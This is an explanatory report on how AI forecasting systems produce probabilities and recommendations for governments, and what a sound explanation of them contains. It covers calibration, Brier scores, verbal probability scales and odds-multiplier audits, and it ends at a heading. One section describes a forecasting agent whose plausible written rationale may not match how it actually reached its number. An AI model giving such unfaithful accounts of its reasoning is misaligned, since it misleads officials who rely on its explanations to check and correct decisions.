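# Explaining AI forecasts and policy recommendations: what an explanation should contain and what governments could require

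## What these systems produce and what it means to explain it

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence to estimate the chance of future events. Investment firms and some government departments use it. Most of the newer systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model can also search the web and run calculations. A user asks a question about the future, and the system returns a probability with written reasons. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Related systems describe possible futures or recommend what a government should do.

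An official who receives such an output will usually want an explanation before acting on it. But a request for an explanation can mean several different things, and a system can meet one of these requests without meeting the others.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

In a hypothetical case, a country buys most of its grain from one foreign supplier, and its food ministry fears that the supplier's government will cut off the trade. The ministry asks an AI system whether the supplier will restrict grain exports within six months and whether the ministry should build a reserve.

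A reply to the question about exports is a forecast, which states that a defined event will happen or a quantity will take some value by a given date, with a probability or a range. RAND, an American research organisation, completed a forecasting system in February 2026. In a forecast commissioned by The Economist, the system gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, according to *The world this wiki*, a summary of the magazine's reporting. The summary also lists the Dutch foreign ministry as a user of CAST, a model that predicts organised political violence up to six months ahead. Governments commonly forecast quantities too. The United Arab Emirates' Emirates Skills platform models which jobs and skills the country will need, and more than 8,300 people used it in its pilot phase.

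A scenario is a description of one possible future, usually without a probability. For the grain ministry, one scenario might be a failed harvest followed by an outright ban. In another, the harvest is ordinary, but the supplier's government taxes exports before an election to keep bread cheap at home. Scenarios help the ministry prepare for futures it had not considered, but they can't be marked wrong the way forecasts can. Simulation produces something similar when it follows each policy option to its likely result. Mindel van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?* (2026), places this use of AI at the stage where officials choose between options.

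The question about the reserve is a request for a recommendation. The clearest government example is again Emirati. In June 2025, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* reported that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The cabinet approved a working version in September 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the system's 32 AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before ministers, compare it with practice abroad, and present recommendations from an approved set of sources.

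A recommendation depends on a forecast, but also on what a reserve costs, how much harm a shortage would do, and who should bear the risk. So two ministers can agree on the chance of a ban and still disagree about the reserve.

### How a forecasting agent works

A forecasting agent is a language model inside a program that lets it search, read and search again before it answers. Each run starts with a question precise enough to be settled later. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment for training and testing such agents, provides the question, the resolution criteria (the exact event, the source used to measure it and the date for settling the question) and a forecast date, which the agent must treat as today. One tool searches for articles and returns a ranked list with short snippets, and another returns the full text of any article on the list.

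The agent reads the results of each query and uses them to write the next one. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a summer 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one such run. The blogger, Scott Alexander, asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents (helper agents that research parts of the question). After five minutes it returned 7%. The reasons it gave were the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the tight timetable of the project that aims to stop them, the public's likely reluctance to use a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and the lack of any routine national count of colds. The output came with 212 sources and cost $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with an exceptional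 record at forecasting) gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

The agent eventually has to turn what it has read into a probability. Developers guide this step with a prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), the prompt has the model restate the question, give reasons why the answer might be no and then why it might be yes, write down an initial probability, and check whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough. In *AlphaBet* (2026), the agent keeps a running record with separate entries for the base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened), the evidence for, the evidence against, the main uncertainties and the current probability.

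These instructions set the order of the reasoning but not how much weight each piece of evidence gets. *LEAP* (2026) describes the common design, in which the model reads everything the search gathered and writes the answer in one or more calls. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 weighed the evidence in a narrative and then assigned a probability without explicitly deriving it. Both papers propose replacing this last step with a calculation that a reader can follow.

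Most serious systems run several times on each question because single runs are unstable. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater and trace the instability to missed information, base rates that do not fit the question, and the randomness of language models. Their system has several agents research the question independently. The plain average of the agents' probabilities was hard to beat. Having a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure gave substantially worse results than the average, because the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The researchers succeeded with a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the runs disagree and searches further to resolve them.

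The next step is a statistical correction that moves the probabilities away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% may get a forecast of 60%.

This matters for explanation because the final number may not match the output of any run. Suppose three runs give 60%, 70% and 80%, and a correction raises their average from 70% to 84%. Each run has a written rationale, but none of the three supports 84%. A reader who receives the best-written one gets reasons for a different forecast.

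A statistical model uses a fixed set of numerical inputs. CAST, built by the non-profit ACLED, uses indicators such as infant mortality and the occurrence of peace talks, along with a record of past violence. *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (The Economist, 2026) reports that ACLED pays some 150 researchers around the world to keep that record, and that its chief data scientist regards past conflict as the best predictor of conflict. Such a model can be too complicated for anyone to follow in detail, but an analyst can change one input, run the model again and see how the output changes. A language-model agent, by contrast, chooses what to read and may choose different sources the next time it runs.

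Unlike a statistical model, the agent can use facts that don't fit into a table. Alur and colleagues give the example of a firm predicting the price of a property. The firm can easily put past sales and market trends into a statistical model, but not a news report that a nearby building has started to tilt, even though anyone reading the report would expect the price to fall.

### Probability, odds, calibration and the Brier score

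Four terms from the study of forecasting recur whenever someone explains or checks one of these numbers.

- A *probability* runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or from 0% to 100%. A 70% chance of rain means that the forecaster expects rain on about seven of every ten days like this one.
- The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 70% gives odds of 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. (The correction in the example above squares the odds: 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%.)
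- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% on a hundred occasions and the event follows on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it follows on ninety, the forecaster was too cautious.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

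The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the squared term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. *Forecast-Dojo* uses a prompt that tells the agent it will be scored with such a rule and warns that both overconfidence and reflexive hedging will worsen its score.

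### Four requests under one name

Suppose the AI system tells the grain ministry that a restriction is likely, and recommends a reserve. People who then ask for an explanation may want any of the following:

- Disclosure that AI was used. The ministry states in its budget papers that an AI system produced the estimate, as some laws require.
- An account of how the system works. This covers the underlying model, the tools, the number of runs, the correction and the past record. It reads much the same whatever the question.
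- The reasons for this output. Why is a restriction likely rather than unlikely, and which evidence made the difference?
- A justification of the decision. Why should the country spend money on stored grain, when it could look for a second supplier or accept the risk?

The field's vocabulary does not distinguish these well. *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, defines five terms. A system is interpretable if people have some sense of how the technology works, and explainable if a wider range of users can understand why it reached a conclusion. It is transparent if people have some access to the data or the algorithm, justifiable if they understand the case for an outcome, and contestable if they have the information they need to argue against it. The briefing notes that writers use these terms inconsistently and that different users need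 different things. For example, an engineer tracing a fault needs detail that would be useless to a minister.

A government can disclose a good deal about an AI system without explaining its recommendations. The Emirati announcement says that AI advises the cabinet, how many advisors there are, what kinds of impact they assess, and that the sources are approved, but it describes no way for a minister, let alone a citizen, to see the reasons behind a particular recommendation.

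Justification differs from the other requests because a person has to answer for it. Van de Laar argues that AI can generate forecasts but cannot decide what is fair or be held accountable as human policymakers are. An AI system can draft the case for the grain reserve, but the minister who signs the order has to defend it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of why a system produced an output is faithful if it describes the actual cause. An explanation that a reader finds convincing is called plausible, and it may or may not be faithful.

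The grain forecast could come with a rationale about drought in the supplier's main growing region, which an agricultural expert would find sensible. But the agent may also have found a betting site's price for the same event and kept its forecast close to that price, so that the drought made no difference to the number. The rationale would then be plausible but unfaithful, and it could mislead ministry officials into watching the weather and expecting the forecast to fall when the rain came. Conversely, "The forecast follows the betting price" would be a faithful explanation, but many officials would find it a poor reason to buy grain.

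Developers often word requests for a rationale in ways that favour plausibility. One prompt in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tells the model to write three sentences that state how it balanced the reliability of sources against their content, justify the resulting probabilities, and highlight the main uncertainties. A model can satisfy this instruction with three good sentences about the topic, because the prompt includes no check on whether they describe how it reached its probabilities. The Royal Society warned in 2019 that plausible explanations could mislead users about how well a system works, and language models write plausible prose more easily than any earlier technology.

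### Why a forecast is harder to explain than a refused loan

Much of the older work on explaining AI concerns decisions about individuals, and the usual example is a refused loan. The applicant wants to know why the bank said no. The bank has already made its decision using existing facts, such as income, debts and missed payments, and the applicant can check these and object if any are wrong. The bank's decision also relies on a forecast of whether the applicant would default, but the bank can check its forecasts against thousands of finished loans.

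The grain ministry is less able to check its forecast. When it reads the explanation, nobody knows whether the supplier will restrict exports. Even afterwards, a single outcome will show little about whether the forecast was good, because a ban can be likely and still not happen. The ministry can look at how accurate the system was on other questions, but for this one it has mainly the explanation to go on.

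Six months is also a short wait for a policy forecast; the one about colds will not resolve until 2040. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British case that did not involve AI but shows the harm a long wait can do. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed part of the probation service to private companies and paid them by results, although data on reoffending take two years to arrive and nobody can attribute them to a single provider. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. Gilbert complains that there was no early signal that would have let someone see the forecast failing and step in.

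A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Alur and colleagues mention the technical term, performative prediction. If the grain ministry announces that a ban is likely and starts buying, prices may rise, and the supplier's government may restrict exports sooner to protect its own consumers. Or the ministry may use the warning to negotiate a supply agreement, and the ban never comes. The forecast will then get a poor Brier score, although it may have been useful and right when it was made. A bank's estimate can also affect a borrower, for instance through the interest rate, but there is still an answer to why the borrower was refused. The ministry cannot interpret its forecast until it knows whether the probability is conditional on the ministry doing nothing, so the explanation has to state this.

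## What is forecast, how likely it is, and how good the record is

Whether a forecast assumes that the ministry does nothing is one of several things a reader has to know before any reasons can help. The reader also needs the exact event, the period, the method for deciding whether the event happened, and a probability or range. Suppose the system's first reply to the grain ministry is this:

> The supplier may well restrict grain exports in the coming months if the harvest disappoints.

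Whatever happens, nobody will be able to show that this was wrong. A two-week delay at customs might count as a restriction, or perhaps only a full ban would. The coming months could end in March or in September. "May well" could stand for 30% or 80%, and after an average harvest the forecast would not apply at all. The ministry could score this version:

> There is a 60% chance that between 1 January and 30 June 2027 the supplier's government will put into force a ban, a quota, or a new or higher tax on wheat exports to our country. The measure must appear in the supplier's official gazette and stay in force for at least 14 days. The ministry will check the gazette on 15 July 2027. The forecast assumes that the ministry neither announces emergency purchases nor signs a new supply agreement before the end of June, and it is void if the ministry does either.

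Specifying the details requires choices that the vague version left open. A ban that a minister announces on television but never publishes does not count. Neither does a slowdown at the ports, although it could leave the country just as short of bread. The ministry may therefore also want a forecast of the quantity delivered, such as an 80% chance that the supplier will deliver between 0.9 and 1.6 million tonnes of wheat in the same six months. Over many such forecasts, about eight in ten results should fall inside the range. A forecaster could achieve that with absurdly wide ranges on most questions, so a common score penalizes width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside the range. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. Deliveries of 1.2 million tonnes would score 0.7, and deliveries of 0.8 million would score 0.7 + 10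 × 0.1 = 1.7.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a similar layout in the prompt for its own AI forecasters, with separate places for the question, the background, the resolution criteria and the fine print. Before giving a probability, the model must write down how much time is left and what the outcome would be if nothing changed.

American intelligence analysts work under a comparable rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, tells them in *Analytic Standards* (2015) to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, because a clear judgement can later be checked for accuracy.

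### Words for probability

Intelligence analysts mostly give the likelihood in words. Both the American directive and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) attach a range of probabilities to each permitted term.

| American term | Range | British term | Range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
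| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

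American and British analysts would both call the ministry's 60% "likely". At 40%, the American would write "unlikely" and the British analyst "a realistic possibility", and a minister who read both might think they disagreed. "Likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

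The British government uses words to express likelihood because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence, which is mostly not numerical. Not everyone in intelligence has agreed. In the 1970s Samuel Wilson, who headed the US Defense Intelligence Agency, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did, as Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can*.

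An official scale defines what the writer means, but readers may not know it or look it up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight sentences from American intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 53%, because the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% when the official range was printed in brackets after the word. A link to the full table made little difference.

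The participants were members of the public, most of them Australian, but professionals differ among themselves too. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high. An official who fears a bread shortage might also call a small chance of one "likely".

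AI systems have to interpret these words as well as write them, for instance when an embassy report calls an export ban "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to rate eleven expressions from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but they rated "possible" at about 51 on average, against about 37 for people, and also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher. The test used the expressions on their own, so it does not show how much these higher ratings would change a forecast about grain.

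A forecasting system already has a probability as a number, so it can print the number. If the ministry's house style requires a word, the system can add the word and its official range, as in "60%, or likely (55–80%)".

### Likelihood and confidence

A 60% forecast can be based on strong or weak evidence. The system may have found forty years of the supplier's trade decisions and reliable harvest data, or only two newspaper articles and a rough base rate. Intelligence analysts describe the strength of the evidence as their confidence in the judgement, which they keep separate from the likelihood of the event.

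British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain what uncertainty remains and, where possible, what would reduce it. American analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because ODNI wants to avoid confusion between the two. For example, "likely, with high confidence" can easily sound more probable than "likely".

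The rule has not ended the confusion. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, traces it to an earlier version of the directive, which required confidence levels without defining them. Agencies chose different criteria, and most products appeared to default to "moderate". The paper also uses two invented examples to show that confidence and likelihood are not independent. An analyst can sensibly express moderate confidence in the judgment that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not low confidence in the judgment that it will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

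The same holds for the grain forecast. If the evidence is thin, the probability should already be closer to the base rate. A confidence statement is still useful if it tells the ministry how far the forecast might move and what news would move it. For example, the system could report that a harvest estimate due in March is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a bad one would raise the forecast to 75% and a good one would lower it to 45%. These two figures must average to the current forecast of 60%. If they averaged 65%, the system would already have reason to raise its forecast. The system can also report how widely its separate runs disagreed. A bare "high confidence" from the model is much less useful, and earlier studies cited by Petridis and colleagues found such statements less reliable than measures of confidence taken from inside the model.

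### What a track record should contain

Since a single outcome cannot show whether 60% was right, the ministry needs results from many past questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the company selling the system reports an average Brier score of 0.137 on 400 forecasts about trade restrictions. That is better than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. The ministry should still ask for a calibration table, which groups the forecasts by probability and shows how often the events in each group happened.

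| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Restrictions that followed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 40% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

The system does well on the many questions where a restriction was improbable. But its high forecasts, the ones that would lead the ministry to buy grain, are far too high. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because if the true chance had been 80%, the count in the last row would have been between 20 and 28 about 95% of the time.

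In the table, restrictions followed on 72 of the 400 questions, or 18%. As a simple baseline, a forecaster who knew this rate from earlier years and gave 18% every time would have scored 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148. The system, with its searching and reasoning, scored only about 7% better.

Even a good calibration table can hide errors if it mixes subjects. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were consistently biased on some of the most consequential subjects. They were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections, according to Belizovsky's *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*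 ("A study from Tel Aviv University", 2026). Crowds and markets made these forecasts, but an AI system could have the same fault. An export ban is a matter of international relations, so the ministry would learn little from a record made up mostly of election forecasts.

Results should also be separated by how far ahead the forecasts were made. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, compares their forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the betting site Polymarket. Using forecasts and prices from the day before the vote, it reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market. The comparison is fair because the forecasts were fixed before the event and the rival is named, but it covers a horizon of one day and very few questions. Alaska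 had not finished counting, and the company calculated that a Republican win there would raise its average score to 0.108, which is about a quarter worse.

The date of each forecast matters because developers often test systems on questions whose answers are already known, and some of that knowledge can leak into the test. The ministry should therefore ask for forecasts that the company published, or gave to a third party, before the event. Those forecasts should also come from the version of the system that the ministry is buying.

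### How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's record of political violence. Others, which the institute calls market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about a new or one-off event.

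In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test that finds no difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute said that the results fit parity better than AI superiority. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

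Good Judgment objected to the human forecasts used in the comparison. The superforecasters' answers date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals, and describes discussion and updating as essential to the method. The company also disputes that the market questions test judgement about new events. One of the institute's examples was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can answer from climate data. Some systems may also be copying market prices.

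The institute had acknowledged that the human forecasts were old. Their age forces it to extrapolate and makes the comparison less reliable as time passes. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The company says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, and that before the September 2025 cut they put the probability of a cut at 100% while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. That one case is weak evidence, because a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, while a wrong forecast of 100% scores 1, the worst possible.

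Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts because professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored 20 points per question below the professionals. Metaculus found that the gap was 1.25 points on 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. By the summer it had shrunk to 0.26 points, which was again not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were now close.

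On short-term questions with clear answers, the best systems are about level with the best people. Good Judgment's point about teams still holds, because Metaculus scores only the forecast in place at one set moment and gives no credit for later updating. A ministry also can't assume that every AI system will do as well. The summer team consisted of the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 scored about 12 points below the Pros. The spring questions all resolved between January and May, so they give little evidence about forecasts of events years ahead.

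### Whether a good record makes reasons unnecessary

Few people ask a weather forecaster for reasons before taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%, because such forecasts have usually been right. One could argue that an AI system with an equally good record needs no written rationale either. A rationale might even do harm, because it can be plausible without reflecting how the system reached its forecast. Good writing cannot, however, improve a system's Brier score, which measures the accuracy of its probability forecasts against actual outcomes.

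This argument works when forecasts are frequent and the results come quickly. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance on *n* occasions, the share of those events that happen will differ from the true rate by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*). Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 61 forecasts. A weather service that gives an 80% chance of rain once a week will make that many in 14 months. A government's forecasts of electricity demand or hospital admissions could build up a record as quickly. In these cases officials have good reason to trust a record over an elegant argument, as long as conditions stay much the same.

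If the grain ministry receives one 80% warning a year, it will need 61 years to check how reliable those warnings are. By then the developer will have replaced the system many times. For forecasts of distant events, such as colds halving by 2040, the result comes too late to help.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to assess, because errors in them barely change an average score. Suppose the true chance of a total embargo is 3% and the system forecasts 1%. The error raises the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.03)² = 0.0004, which is too little to notice in a published average, even though the ministry would be planning for an embargo as if it were a third as likely as it really is.

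A good record on ordinary questions may also not carry over to unusual ones. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another happens) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, during the year, and AI did solve one. That miss alone would prove little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander describes the same error year after year.

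Even a long record is hard to interpret when a government acts on the forecasts. In the invented calibration table, restrictions followed only 15 of the 30 warnings at 80%, which made the system look overconfident. But if the importing governments negotiated after 12 of these warnings and no restriction followed, then restrictions followed 15 of the other 18, or 83%, and the system may have been well calibrated. One could exclude the forecasts on which governments acted, as the void clause in the grain forecast does. That would leave fewer and perhaps unusual cases, since governments may have ignored the warnings they found least convincing.

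The ministry therefore needs reasons as well as a record for the grain decision. The reasons may show that the forecast relies on a trade agreement that has since expired, or that the system has counted the same drought twice, although they cannot prove that 60% is right.

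## How the evidence adds up to the number

An official can tell that a system has counted a drought twice only if the explanation shows how far each piece of evidence moved the forecast. Most written rationales do not show this. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* includes four AI systems' reports on whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026, the day after it closed at $297.84. OpenAI's o3-deep-research listed reasons for and against, assumed that the price typically moves by about 1% a day, and put the chance of the required 0.7% rise at 30–40%. It then mentioned the share's momentum and some market risks and settled on 45%. A reader can't tell how many percentage points the momentum added. The 30–40% estimate is also too high, because a standard deviation of 1% a day implies a chance of about 24%.

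An explanation can instead state a starting value and how much each piece of evidence changes it, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The changes can be factors that multiply the odds for a language-model agent, while for a statistical model they are usually amounts added to the starting value to get the prediction.

### Multiplying the odds

AuditForecast, the system that *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* proposes, makes a single agent fill in a fixed form in three stages.

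The forecast begins with a base probability, the chance of the event if things continue on their expected course. After a short search, the agent decides whether a quantitative model suits the question. If so, it writes down the model, its assumptions and the inputs it needs before looking for those inputs. For the Apple question, the agent assumed that the price was as likely to rise as to fall. It started from an overnight price of $296.71 and used past movements and option prices to estimate that the standard deviation of a day's movement was 1.53%. For the event to happen, the price had to rise by at least 0.72 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a rise is 24%.

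In the second stage, the agent looks for relevant facts missing from the model. Each fact must pass two checks. In the scope check, the agent determines whether the base probability already includes the fact. In the independence check, it determines whether the fact shares a cause with another factor on the list, and if so, it merges the two or drops one.

Finally, the agent gives each remaining factor an odds multiplier. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. A multiplier above 1 raises the forecast and one below 1 lowers it. The agent turns the base probability *p*₀ into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability:

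*o* = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

*p* = *o*/(1 + *o*)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, P(event | evidence) = P(evidence | event) × P(event)/P(evidence). Dividing this by the same expression for the event not happening cancels P(evidence), so the new odds equal the old odds times the multiplier. With several pieces of evidence, multiplying the old odds by each separate multiplier gives the right answer only if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the event happens, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of another.

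For Apple, the base odds that the share would close above $300 were 0.31. The agent multiplied them by 0.85 for weak overnight prices in stock-index futures, by 0.78 because the share had risen above $300 on four recent days but closed above it only once, and by 1.12 for strong earnings and a share buyback. The result was odds of 0.23, or a probability of 19%. The share did not close above $300.

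A reader can dispute a particular line of the calculation whatever the outcome. The agent recorded the fall in the futures at about midnight and took its Apple price an hour later, when that price was already below the previous close. The starting price therefore probably reflected the fall in the futures, so multiplying by 0.85 counted it twice. Without that multiplier, the forecast would have been 21%.

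### The grain forecast and the repeated harvest

The 60% forecast in the grain case covered any ban, quota or tax. Suppose the ministry now asks about an outright ban in the same six months. The supplier introduced a ban in 4 of the past 40 half-years, so the base rate is 10%. The agent finds three factors.

| Step | Multiplier | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.111 | 10% |
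| Poor harvest | 3 | 0.333 | 25% |
| Rising domestic grain prices | 1.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Trade agreement with the supplier | 0.8 | 0.4 | 29% |

An analyst can compare the first multiplier with history. Suppose poor harvests came before 3 of the 4 bans (75%) and before 9 of the 36 half-years without a ban (25%). Dividing 75% by 25% gives 3. But this is based on only four bans. The result would have been 4 if poor harvests had come before all four, and 2 if they had come before only two.

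The second multiplier is a bigger problem, because grain prices usually rise after a poor harvest. If the price rise adds no information beyond the harvest itself, including it counts the same evidence twice. Without the second multiplier, the odds are 0.111 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.267, which is a probability of 21%. The difference between 29% and 21% could determine whether the reserve is worth its cost.

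Often the second fact only partly repeats the first. The right multiplier for prices then comes from comparing only half-years with a poor harvest. If prices rose in 90% of the poor-harvest half-years that led to a ban and in 90% of those that did not, the multiplier is 1 and the rise in prices does not change the forecast. If the shares were 90% and 75%, the multiplier is 1.2 and the forecast is 24%.

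The base rate can matter more than any of this. If all four bans came in the last ten years, an analyst could reasonably count only those years and start from 4 in 20, or 20%. The three original multipliers would then give 47%. An explanation should give the period and cases behind the base rate, and preferably the result from at least one other reasonable choice.

Double counting is common in real forecasts as well. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* reports that the independence check merged related factors on 43% of the events in one test. On those events, the agent kept an average of 1.1 factors with the check and 2.6 without it. Without the check, the extra factors pushed the forecasts further from the base probability, and the Brier score worsened from 0.088 to 0.104. Even with the check, two stronger language models used as judges put the rate of double counting at 5.8% and 8.7%.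 Both put it at 12.7% without the check.

### How accurate the multiplied forecasts were

The researchers compared AuditForecast with market prices at the time of each forecast and with an ordinary search agent that used the same language model. The table gives Brier scores on Polymarket and on Kalshi, another prediction market.

| Language model | Site | Search agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
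|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast did better than the search agent in every comparison. It beat the market price on Polymarket with all three models, but on Kalshi only with GPT-5.4. So showing the arithmetic did not reduce accuracy here and may have improved it.

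It was much easier to set a base probability for these questions than for the grain question. All of them resolved within a week of the forecast, and many were about share prices, for which analysts have well-tested models. The grain ministry has only a count of four bans to work from. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the factors improved the score only to 0.094.

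In a smaller test, meant to isolate the effect of the multiplication, the agent kept the same procedure but weighed the factors in prose at the end. The score went from 0.076 to 0.082. This is consistent with the earlier result, but the test's 37 events are too few to settle the question.

Another comparison shows why the starting value needs its own justification. On 149 questions, the researchers let an agent list its evidence, weight each item and combine the weights by any method. It nearly always started at 50% and added or subtracted, as in 0.50 − 0.13 = 0.37. Nothing supports the 50%, which for the grain ban would be five times the base rate, even though the sum is easy to follow. Adding points also shifts a forecast by the same amount whatever its starting probability. Ten extra points take 1% to 11% and 50% to 60%, whereas multiplying the odds by 3 takes 1% to about 3% and 50% to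 75%. The free-form agent was less accurate than AuditForecast on both sites.

### What the audit of the steps found

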